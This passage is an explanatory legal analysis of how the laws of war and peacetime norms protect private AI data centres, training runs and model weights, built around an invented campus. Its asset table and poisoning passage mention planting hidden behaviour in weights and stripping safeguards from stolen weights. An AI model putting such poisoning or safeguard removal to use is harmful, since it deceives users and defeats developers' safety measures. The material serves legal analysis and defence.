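# Civilian Protection Norms for Privately Owned AI Infrastructure in Cyber Conflict

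## AI developers' assets, the operations that threaten them and the law that could apply

Civilian protection norms for AI infrastructure are rules that limit what states may do to the data centres, training systems and AI models of private companies. They include treaties on the conduct of war, general duties that states owe one another at all times, and voluntary commitments made at the United Nations. The best-known treaties are the Geneva Conventions. In 2017 Microsoft proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" to give civilians comparable protection from state hacking in peacetime.

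Most of the difficulty arises with cyber operations, meaning any use of computer networks to spy on, alter, disable or destroy a system or its data. Governments wrote the laws of war with shells and bombs in mind, but an intruder can copy a file or freeze a server without causing physical damage. Data centres also face physical attacks. On 1 March 2026, drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

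### Compute, training runs and weights

An AI developer has three assets that a hostile state might target. Compute consists of specialised chips, called accelerators, and the buildings, power supply and cooling that keep them running. A training run uses thousands of accelerators, often for months, to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Model weights are the resulting numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

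Accelerators are expensive and slow to replace, but nobody can steal them over a network. A training run exists only while the machines are working on it, so interrupting one mostly wastes time, and engineers limit that loss by saving the partly trained model at intervals as a "checkpoint". Weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

Private companies own most AI infrastructure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the most capable models come from a few firms in the United States and China, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. The firm that trains a model may own its data centre or rent space in one from a cloud provider, so the weights and the building can have different owners.

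Armed forces are customers of commercial cloud companies because they cannot easily build the same infrastructure themselves. Modern militaries collect more sensor data than their own computers can handle, and they want AI for intelligence, surveillance, decision support and targeting. UNIDIR describes commercial cloud companies as the only ones now able to manage computing on that scale. The same data centres therefore run both military and civilian work.

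### The example campus

The example campus is an invented facility that makes the rules easier to follow. Of its 100,000 accelerators, 70,000 are training the company's next model, 27,000 run the current model for the public, and 3,000 run it for a military customer. The company is incorporated in State A, the campus is in State B, and the adversary is State C.

The current model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so its weights take up two terabytes and would fit on a single large hard drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each.

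### What an intruder can do

Once State C is inside the company's network, it can copy, corrupt, delete or disable the company's assets. The consequences of each operation depend on the asset.

| Asset | Copy | Corrupt | Delete | Disable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Not possible for the hardware; an intruder can take designs and configurations | Alter control software so that chips miscalculate or overheat | Wipe the software that assigns work to the machines | Cut power, cooling or network connections |
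| Training run | Take the code, the training data and the checkpoints | Poison the data or change the code | Erase the data and checkpoints | Halt the run until engineers restart it |
| Model weights | Exfiltrate the file, leaving the original in place | Change the numbers or plant a hidden behaviour | Erase the file and its backups | Encrypt the file or lock the owner out |

Developers discuss exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system, more than any other operation. It gives the thief a finished model without paying to train it, and the developer loses control over how the copy is used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves. An adversary with the weights could therefore remove those safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. The developer still has a working model and may not notice the copying.

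Corruption is harder to detect and can be harder to undo. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data to weaken the resulting model or make it behave as the attacker wants. The attacker may not need to break in, because developers collect much of their data from outside. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written with staff from the leading AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for developers to isolate and screen all external data, but concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. If State C poisoned the data for the run on the campus's 70,000 training accelerators, the company might not find out until the model was finished, if at all.

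Deleting a two-terabyte file is a nuisance if backups survive, but losing every copy destroys the product of an entire training run. The harm from a disabling operation depends on how long it lasts and what else shares the equipment. If State C shuts off cooling for the whole campus to stop the 3,000 military accelerators, the other 97,000 stop as well.

### How well developers can defend weights against a state

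The usual measure is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. The definitions below follow the wording in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | What the system can withstand |
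|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional, opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

For international law, the important division is between SL3 and SL4, because SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop mainly the intelligence and military services of powerful states. RAND (2024), summarising the report, illustrated the gap in ability between attackers with one method of attack, finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have a chance of success below 20%, while the most capable state might have one above 80%. The report covers 38 such methods, from tricking an employee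 to a military takeover of the site.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated in September 2024 that no company was meeting SL3. Two years later, security is somewhat better, but not against states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Firmer evidence supports the same conclusion. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods,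 and added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level; *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta) reports both statements. A developer has little reason to exaggerate a weakness of this kind, so Anthropic's admission deserves more weight than the anonymous rating.

AI developers are spending heavily on security. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to gain time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment with human values, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had by then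 found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights.

SL5 is much further off. Thiergart and colleagues envisage an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Their draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It would have developers keep weights on a network with no outside connection, inside enclosures whose outgoing data links are physically slow.

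Slow links lengthen the time needed to steal a model's weights. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second, State C could copy the example campus's two terabytes of weights (16 trillion bits) in about 27 minutes. Over one limited to a megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days, which gives the defenders a reasonable chance of noticing. Such limits also slow the company's own engineers, who need to move large files, and according to the draft, they may make training spread over several sites infeasible.

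Even with well-protected weights, a developer would still be open to other attacks. Another RAND report extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the knowledge of how to build a model, which is harder to protect because it is spread across many people and documents. The SL scale measures protection against theft, so it does not directly show how long the campus could keep running if State C tried to shut it down.

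### Three layers of rules

Developers cannot currently keep a determined state out by technical means alone, so the legal limits on what that state may do also matter. Those limits depend first on whether there is a war.

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols, and customary law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The detailed rules on targeting are mostly in Additional Protocol I of 1977 and customary law. Under these rules, each side may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective, rather than a civilian object, only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action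 and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

Two further rules protect civilians when the target is lawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rules on precautions require the attacker to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. The defending state must also, where feasible, protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks, a duty known as passive precautions.

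These rules apply to computers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, considers technology companies' staff and infrastructure to be civilian and protected from attack (*Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict*, 2026). Staff can lose this protection by participating directly in hostilities, and infrastructure can lose it by becoming a military objective. IHL defines an "attack" as an act of violence against an adversary, but states disagree over whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage can qualify. Much of the debate refers to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding 2017 restatement by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations.

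These IHL rules apply only in an armed conflict. An armed conflict exists between states whenever they use armed force against each other, even if neither declares war. Violence between a state and an armed group, or between armed groups within a state, qualifies only if it is protracted and the groups are organised. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out this test in its 1995 *Tadić* decision, and courts and governments have relied on it since. Even during a war, IHL governs only conduct connected with the conflict, so it does not cover an unrelated theft by a criminal gang.

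It is less clear whether cyber operations can start an armed conflict on their own. The Tallinn experts accepted that hostilities might consist entirely of cyber operations, but they disagreed about how much violence an armed conflict requires, and in 2017 they knew of no conflict that states had publicly described as beginning that way. If State C, at peace with everyone, copied the weights from the example campus, no armed conflict would result, and the targeting rules of the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols would not apply. If C's malware instead made the cooling system fail and burned out thousands of accelerators, a lawyer could argue that C had resorted to armed force against State B. That argument would be unnecessary if B and C were already firing missiles at each other, because an armed conflict would already exist.

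The second layer, general international law, applies in peace and, alongside IHL, in war. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Customary law forbids coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and many governments hold that some intrusions also violate the sovereignty of the state where the computers stand. A state that breaks one of these rules must stop and make amends. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law permits as pressure on the wrongdoer. None of these rules mentions AI companies, and none plainly prohibits espionage as such, so they may not protect a developer's most valuable asset, which is a file that spies could copy.

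Voluntary norms make up the third layer. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure, meaning facilities that a state designates as essential to its society or economy. The norms are meant for peacetime, when IHL offers no protection, and they are often more specific than general international law. But breaking one is not in itself unlawful, and the norm on critical infrastructure covers an AI campus only if the campus is designated as such.

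### Ownership, dual use and attribution

Private ownership complicates all three layers because international law mostly governs relations between states. The company that owns the example campus loses its weights or machines, but it cannot take countermeasures, and the duties State C may have broken are owed to other states. State B can complain about an intrusion on its territory. State A has an interest in a company incorporated under its law, but that interest does not mean State A has itself suffered a violation. In war, an object's use can make it a military objective even if it is privately owned.

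The 3,000 accelerators working for the military customer raise a separate problem. IHL classifies every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. It has no "dual-use" category, the common term for facilities that serve military and civilian users at once. How the rule applies to a campus that is 3% military is contested, and part of the dispute is over whether the "object" is the whole site, one building or a group of machines. The ICRC urges states to separate military from civilian infrastructure where feasible, which would make the question easier, but cloud providers tend to mix the two because they save money by moving work to whichever machines are free.

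Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state is legally responsible for it. A drone strike leaves wreckage to examine, and often a government claims it. A network intrusion can be harder to trace because it may pass through rented servers in several countries, and the first investigator is usually the victim or another company. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that intruders had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. No court had tested that judgement. Legal responsibility also requires a sufficient link between the hackers and the government, which can be hard to prove, and the ICRC cites threat analysts who have counted dozens of civilian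 hacker groups taking part in wars between states since 2022.

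## When a data centre becomes a lawful military target

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective, and may be attacked, only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Neutralising an object includes switching it off, so the definition fits cyber operations as well as missile strikes.

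Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the same definition binds them as customary law. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, explains it in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a July 2026 primer in Just Security. He points out that calling infrastructure "critical" or "essential" has no legal effect on whether it is a military objective. A data centre can be a military objective even if it keeps hospitals running, and one that hosts only video games is still a civilian object. Expected harm to civilians is considered later, under proportionality.

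### Nature, location, purpose and use

An object contributes to military action by its nature if it is military in character even when idle, like a warship or an army's command network. Commercial infrastructure does not meet this test. The late legal scholar Yoram Dinstein thought that oil installations did, because modern armies depend on oil. W. Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, writes in *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the prevailing view is that they do not. Dinstein's reasoning could extend to large data centres once armies depend on compute, and they would then be permanent targets because status by nature does not lapse.

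A data centre's location rarely determines whether it is a lawful military target. Moffett and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, give the example of one inside a secure military area, close to the forces that need its results quickly.

"Use" means what the object is doing when it is attacked. The share of civilian use does not matter for this criterion. A power station that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to households.

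Purpose means intended future use. This criterion is easy to abuse because the attacker has to predict what the enemy will do. The Tallinn Manual sets no minimum probability. The test in its commentary is whether a reasonable attacker would find the available information reliable enough to conclude that the enemy is going to convert the object to military use. A US Navy handbook gives the example of a civilian airport, whose runways could qualify once the runways at military bases are out of action. By the same logic, an attacker that destroyed an army's own data centres would strengthen its case for attacking commercial ones that the army could move its work to.

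Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu take a wider view in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They argue that a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that privately owned servers could also qualify as targets because of their capabilities. One of their examples is unusually powerful computers that could run battlefield simulations, which describes almost any large AI training site. Unlike a contract, which is good evidence of intention, processing power shows only what a machine could do, and Schmitt expressly excludes "mere capacity for conversion to military use". Alcala and Nasu themselves warn against presuming that any such facility is a target.

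### One facility at a time

Many cloud companies have military contracts, but a contract with the company does not make all its buildings lawful targets. Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt argue in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that the object under attack must itself serve the armed forces, or be about to. Amazon, for example, supplies cloud services to the Pentagon, but US rules generally require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on American bases, so a particular Amazon data centre abroad might do no military work. This position is consistent with Alcala and Nasu's, because a contract that names a facility is evidence about that facility.

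Under the same rule, an attacker cannot classify a whole company or industry as a military objective. Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, has brought this point into dispute. Between mid-July and late August 2026, Ukrainian drones struck more than twenty of the company's warehouses and killed at least 15 people. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the first warehouses struck supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. Schmitt concluded that, if so, those warehouses were contributing to Russia's military action when the drones hit them, but that this did not settle the status of any other Wildberries warehouse.

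Davit Khachatryan's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) examined the campaign after it had grown. Zelensky had also called the strikes "long-range sanctions", but Khachatryan observes that sanctions apply to companies, whereas the law of targeting applies to objects. An air defence network may sometimes count as one target because its parts perform a military function together, but the Wildberries warehouses share only an owner. Khachatryan also distinguishes a supply depot from a marketplace. A warehouse is in military use if equipment is passing through it to the army, but not if it stocks electronics for anyone to order, even if some of the buyers are soldiers.

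Evidence from some warehouses can still support a conclusion about another. But because the network has roughly 200 major facilities, Khachatryan thinks an attacker would need a great deal of current evidence before relying on such a conclusion.

The opposing argument relies on history and on Ukraine's position as the weaker side. Kyiv Independent's *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target* notes that the Allies deliberately bombed German industry and railways in the Second World War. That precedent is more than thirty years older than the Protocol's definition, which Ukraine has accepted. Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime* also reports that Ukraine's own prosecutors classify Russian strikes on the Ukrainian delivery company Nova Poshta as war crimes.

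If an AI developer has ten data centres and one runs targeting software for an army, the rule protects the other nine unless the attacker has evidence about them too. Lawyers disagree about how far to divide a single site. If the site has separate buildings, Schmitt treats only those in military use as possible targets. Within one building, the majority view is that military use of any part makes the whole building a military objective. Schmitt is among the minority who would protect the rest if the attacker can identify and strike the military part alone. Costa Rica goes further for cyber operations. Its 2023 statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, calls for a separate judgement on each computer, cable or router that can be separated from the network.

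### Contribution and advantage

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual accepts indirect contributions, though other authorities require them to be real, not speculative. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of a data centre that would not meet the threshold because it only stores personnel records for civilian park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

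The advantage must be military and definite. Under the US Manual, it must be "concrete and perceptible" but need not be immediate. Economic damage, frightened civilians and pressure on a government to negotiate do not count. However, the commission that settled claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia described effective pressure to end a conflict as an evident military advantage. Schmitt rejects that reasoning because it deprives the word "military" of meaning.

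Cloud computing makes military advantage hard to judge because providers keep spare copies of data and can move work between sites. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one server might offer no definite advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. UNIDIR disagrees and says the assessment must ignore such backups. Klonowska and Schmitt take a middle position, that striking one of several data centres still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, which can justify less civilian harm than a larger advantage could.

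Each of the outer positions has a problem. UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on the circumstances at the time, since a working backup is one of those circumstances. Alcala and Nasu's position could protect every copy in turn, so an army could shield its data simply by duplicating it. The middle position avoids both problems but relies heavily on the proportionality assessment that follows.

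### Doubt about what a data centre is doing

If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) of the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. States apply this rule to computers in different ways. France follows the presumption and expressly departs from the Tallinn Manual, which it reads as requiring only a careful assessment. Germany calls for a careful assessment first and applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain.

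The United States long rejected the presumption. In 1985 its Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the rule would help guerrillas and encourage war-crimes accusations against American prisoners. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Its Law of War Manual now tells commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective, and presents this as customary law. James Schoettler, in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), calls the claim remarkable. The ICRC left the presumption out of its 2005 list of customary rules, presumably because states disagreed about it. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both groups.

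The change may be modest in practice. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the old text already prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Commanders therefore already needed some evidence before the revision, and they still do. The new wording differs in making civilian status the starting point.

No rule specifies how certain an attacker must be that a data centre is a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt say the answer depends on the target's value, the attack's chance of success, the remaining uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Weak evidence might therefore justify disabling an isolated server but not burning down a data centre that runs a country's banks. The attacker must also determine that the target is lawful before striking it. Iranian state television said that Iran hit Amazon's data centres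 in March "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Taken literally, that explanation would make the attack unlawful.

Doubt will be common because data centres look much the same from outside. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves". But an intruder inside the network may be able to see what each customer is running. A state that launches a cyberattack could therefore have less excuse for a mistake than one that sends a drone.

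### Which AI work counts

The clearest case is a data centre that runs a model for an army at war. Klonowska and Schmitt regard data centres as self-evidently contributing to military action when they support operational planning, power military AI systems, or store and process military intelligence. Kubo Mačák, another specialist in humanitarian law, also cited intelligence storage and military AI tools when discussing Ukraine's strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex, according to Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*. Hosting propaganda accounts or networks of automated social media accounts is not enough on its own, as UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* reports. A ministry's use of a chatbot to answer questions about park permits would not be enough either.

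A data centre does not become a lawful target just because a model used by the military was trained there. The Intercept raised this question about an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana where Anthropic trained part of its Claude model, which American forces reportedly used in their air campaign against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that the facts at the moment of the strike matter, not past usage. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that having trained a model before its deployment is not enough. In practical terms, destroying the data centre also would not deprive an army of the model once the finished weights are running elsewhere.

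Kalpouzos said, however, that a data centre could become targetable if it is currently training a model that an army uses in operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. The data centre then resembles a factory still filling an army's order, because its present work contributes to military action even though the army will receive the product later.

A company training a general model for the public is a harder case. Khachatryan's distinction between a marketplace and a supply depot helps here. If an army might subscribe to the model after its release, like any other customer, the training resembles stocking a marketplace. If the army has already arranged to put the new model into its targeting system, the attacker has evidence of a planned military use. The attacker must still show that the attack would bring a definite military advantage. A training run with eight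 months left may finish after the war, and if engineers keep checkpoints at another site, an attack may delay the training by only a few weeks.

Moffett and Travers suggest that a data centre could qualify as a military target by purpose, meaning its intended future use, if it has an explicit contract to host military AI. A scheduled opening is weaker evidence. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that the Sberbank data centre Ukraine struck in October 2026 was due to host Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027, but that date does not show that the Russian army would use the machine.

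General research usually fails both tests. A better training method might help an army one day, but so might advances in batteries or medicine. A research cluster with no military user comes close to being a target only on the wider reading, in which a computer's capability can show its purpose.

### Can economic importance make an AI developer a target?

The United States interprets "military action" to include an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. On this view, an attacker may sometimes strike an object because its revenue funds the war. The usual example is oil for export. The Public International Law & Policy Group's *International Humanitarian Law in Focus* (2025) used similar reasoning to defend Ukraine's strikes on facilities that generate revenue for Russia's war.

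Most states and commentators reject the American interpretation. Almost every productive business pays taxes, so the argument could turn most of an economy into a target. The military effect is also hard to predict. Schmitt notes that it depends on markets, national budgets and procurement decisions, any of which could prevent the lost income from reducing what reaches the front.

Biggerstaff replies that the United States does not treat revenue alone as sufficient. A former Pentagon general counsel has said that each extra link between an object and military action generally makes the advantage of attacking it less certain. Biggerstaff argues that an attacker can sometimes "follow the money" to military operations, and that the law has no special exemption for exports. Ukraine's security chief has said that oil provides about 90% of Russia's defence budget. Biggerstaff reasons that the more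 a war depends on a single source of income, the more likely it is that an attacker can prove the connection.

Even under the American interpretation, an ordinary AI developer's revenue would be a weak basis for treating its data centres as military objectives. The developer pays tax on its subscription income into a general budget, only part of which buys weapons. That link is less direct than the one between a state's oil exports and its army, and the treasury can borrow to replace lost tax revenue. The case would be stronger against a state-owned developer whose profits went directly to the armed forces. Under the majority view, neither company's revenue would make its data centres military objectives.

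If arms factories need a developer's model to design missiles or schedule production, the data centre running it may contribute to military action, whether or not financing the war effort also counts as a contribution. Retaliation alone does not make a data centre a lawful target. UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* reports that Zelensky described a strike on a Yandex data centre as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian ones. The Protocol prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so the site's own military role would still have to justify the strike.

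### The example campus, with and without its military customer

Suppose State B, where the example campus is, is at war with State C. One building holds the 70,000 training accelerators, and a second holds the other 30,000. One cooling plant serves both buildings.

In the case without a military customer, all 30,000 accelerators in the second building run the current model for the public. Neither building is military by nature, the campus is not on a base, and no armed force is using it. State C may suspect that B's army would take over the accelerators in an emergency, but the fact that they could be converted to military use does not show that this is their purpose. The taxes the company pays do not make the campus a military target on the majority view, and probably do not on the American one. The whole campus is therefore a civilian object, and C may not attack it. If a signed agreement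 gave B's army 20,000 accelerators from next month, the building housing them would no longer be a civilian object.

Now suppose the campus does have the customer, and that it is B's army, which uses 3,000 accelerators to find targets in drone footage. Those machines make an effective contribution to military action, even though they are only 3% of the campus. If losing them would slow B's strikes, C also gains a definite military advantage. If B could move the work to another data centre within minutes, the outcome depends on the dispute over backups. C's case might fail under Alcala and Nasu's approach, while Klonowska and Schmitt would accept a small advantage.

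On the majority view, the entire second building is then a military objective, including the 27,000 accelerators that serve the public. Costa Rica's approach would confine a cyber operation to the 3,000 military machines if C can separate them from the rest. The cooling plant may also be a military objective, for the same reason as the power station that supplies a command post.

C must assess the training building separately. If B's army has no arrangement to use the next model, the building remains civilian, even though the same company owns it and it stands beside a target. If the company is training the model to B's specifications for use in the current war, C has a serious argument that the training building is also a lawful target.

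The customer's identity matters as much as its work. If the 3,000 accelerators served the army of a state outside the war, for purposes unrelated to the war, they would contribute nothing to B's military action. If B's army cancelled its contract and moved out, the second building would become civilian again, unless C had good reason to expect the army to return.

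## Whether copying, corrupting or deleting model weights is restricted in war

Even when an AI campus is a civilian object, much of what State C could do to it over a network may not be an "attack" in the legal sense. Proportionality and most of the rules on precautions apply only to attacks, and the ban on attacking civilian property protects "objects". An operation against model weights therefore raises the questions of whether it is an attack and whether a computer file is an object. Most governments have not answered either question, and those that have disagree on both.

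### What counts as an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence, whether in offence or defence. Schmitt's *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* (2012) distinguishes this term from "armed attack" in the United Nations Charter, which concerns when a state may use force in self-defence. During a war, a single rifle shot is an attack under Article 49.

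Lawyers usually take "violence" to refer to an operation's consequences, so releasing nerve gas is an attack although nothing explodes. Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual similarly defines a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Malware that overheats accelerators until they burn out meets this test.

An operation that leaves a machine physically intact but useless is harder to classify. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that loss of functionality alone never counted as damage. The majority thought it did if the owner had to replace physical components to get the machine working again. Part of that majority also counted cases where the owner had to reinstall the operating system or data that the machine needed to do its job. A few experts thought that any loss of functionality was damage, however it was caused.

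Israel has taken the clearest narrow position on what counts as an attack. It requires expected physical damage, and loss of functionality matters only as a step towards such damage. For instance, cutting the electricity to a military airfield would be an attack if the attacker expected an aircraft to crash as a result. In its statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database of national positions, Israel argues that economic sanctions, seizure of property and some kinds of electronic warfare have historically never counted as attacks. Australia, the Czech Republic, Denmark and the United Kingdom instead ask whether the effects resemble those of conventional weapons. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a UNIDIR report, classes these positions as narrow too, although some of their wording is open to interpretation.

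France has a much lower threshold. It considers an operation an attack when the targeted systems "no longer provide the service for which they were implemented". Temporary or reversible effects can qualify, but only if the enemy has to act to restore the system, such as by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. Germany also counts harm to information stored on a system, and Costa Rica says that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify. The ICRC considers an operation an attack if it is designed to disable a computer or network, by physical or cyber means.

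Some positions are hard to classify as narrow or broad. New Zealand's definition of attack includes loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and classify the position as narrow, but CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists it as broad. According to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series*, a recent Ukrainian Green Paper presents its view as a "middle position" between the Tallinn majority and a broader reading.

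### Whether data is an "object"

The second dispute is over whether data counts as an object under the Tallinn Manual's Rule 100, which repeats the definition of a military objective. Most of the experts thought that an object had to be visible and tangible, and that data is neither. In their view, the targeting rules still apply if an operation against data damages a machine or causes a sufficient loss of functionality, but the loss of the data itself does not count as damage to an object.

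A minority of the experts would have treated some data as objects, because otherwise an army could freely erase a country's tax records or bank accounts. The ICRC has the same concern about what it calls essential civilian data, such as medical records, social security data and companies' client files. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), Lindsay Freeman of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that the majority view oddly protects paper copies of wills and medical files but not digital versions. Freeman also argues that the Tallinn debates are out of date. Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of "wiper", malware that destroys data, in a war that began after the experts had finished.

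Defenders of the majority view reply that the governments drafting the Protocol in the 1970s had physical things in mind, and that the meaning of "object" has not changed since. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* sets out the usual counterargument that IHL already uses the word more broadly than everyday speech does, since the term covers places and animals.

Another objection is that treating all data as objects would prohibit too much. Replacing the content of an enemy press agency's website would become an attack on a civilian object, even though armies have long spread propaganda. In response, CCDCOE suggests that the long and unopposed practice of states may have created a specific permission for psychological operations. That permission would not cover deleting an AI model.

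Versions of the broad view differ in how clearly they cover model weights. If all data are objects, as Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania hold, weights are too. If only essential civilian data qualify, whether weights do depends on who relies on the model. The weights of a model that helps hospitals schedule operations might qualify, but those of an unreleased commercial model probably would not, however much it cost to train.

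The table combines the states named by Biggio and Kastelic with those named by CCDCOE. It leaves out New Zealand and Ukraine, whose positions on attack are hard to classify.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Can an operation be an attack without physical damage or comparable effects? | No: Australia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, Peru, United Kingdom | Yes: Austria, Bolivia, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan, Slovenia |
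| Is data an object? | No: Chile, Denmark, Israel | Yes: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Romania |

Counts of states' positions differ slightly because researchers rely on different documents. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states had commented on the meaning of "attack". Of these, 12 took a broad view, six took a narrow one, and six took neither. Only 11 states had addressed whether data is an object. Seven said it is, two said it is not, and two wanted further study.

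More states have therefore endorsed the broad readings than the narrow one, but too few have taken a position to establish a customary rule. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 states had published any position on international law in cyberspace by October 2026. Neither list includes the United States or China, home to the most capable AI developers. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is closer to the narrow reading, since it treats reversible or temporary effects as a sign that an operation is not an attack.

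In 2024 the ICRC and six states, including China and France, launched an initiative to strengthen respect for IHL, which includes a group on cyber operations. Wen Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser to the initiative, wrote in April 2026 that no IHL treaty explicitly mentions data and that overly restrictive readings of "attack" were hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. In July the ICRC was still urging states at the UN to focus on non-physical damage and digital data (*Global Mechanism on ICTs*, 2026).

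The initiative published practical guidance in November, ahead of a conference in Jordan scheduled for 7 December, according to ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026). The conference's preparations covered information technology, but the United States, Russia and Israel had not joined the initiative, according to The National's *Jordan to host talks on upholding laws of war* (2026). Israel and the United States have a strong interest in the outcome because Israel holds the narrow view on both questions and the United States has the most AI infrastructure to protect.

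### Four operations on the example campus

If the example campus has no military customer and State B, where it is located, is at war with State C, every part of the campus is a civilian object. On the narrow reading used here, an operation is an attack only if it causes injury, physical damage or a loss of functionality that can be repaired only by replacing components, and data is not an object. On the broad reading, loss of functionality is enough, and all data counts as an object. A government could also take the broad view on one question and the narrow view on the other.

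First, C copies the two terabytes of weights for the company's current model. The public can still use the model, the file is unchanged and no machine needs repair. Copying is not an attack under the narrow reading, and it is very unlikely to be one under the broad reading, because C has not disabled a system or damaged an object.

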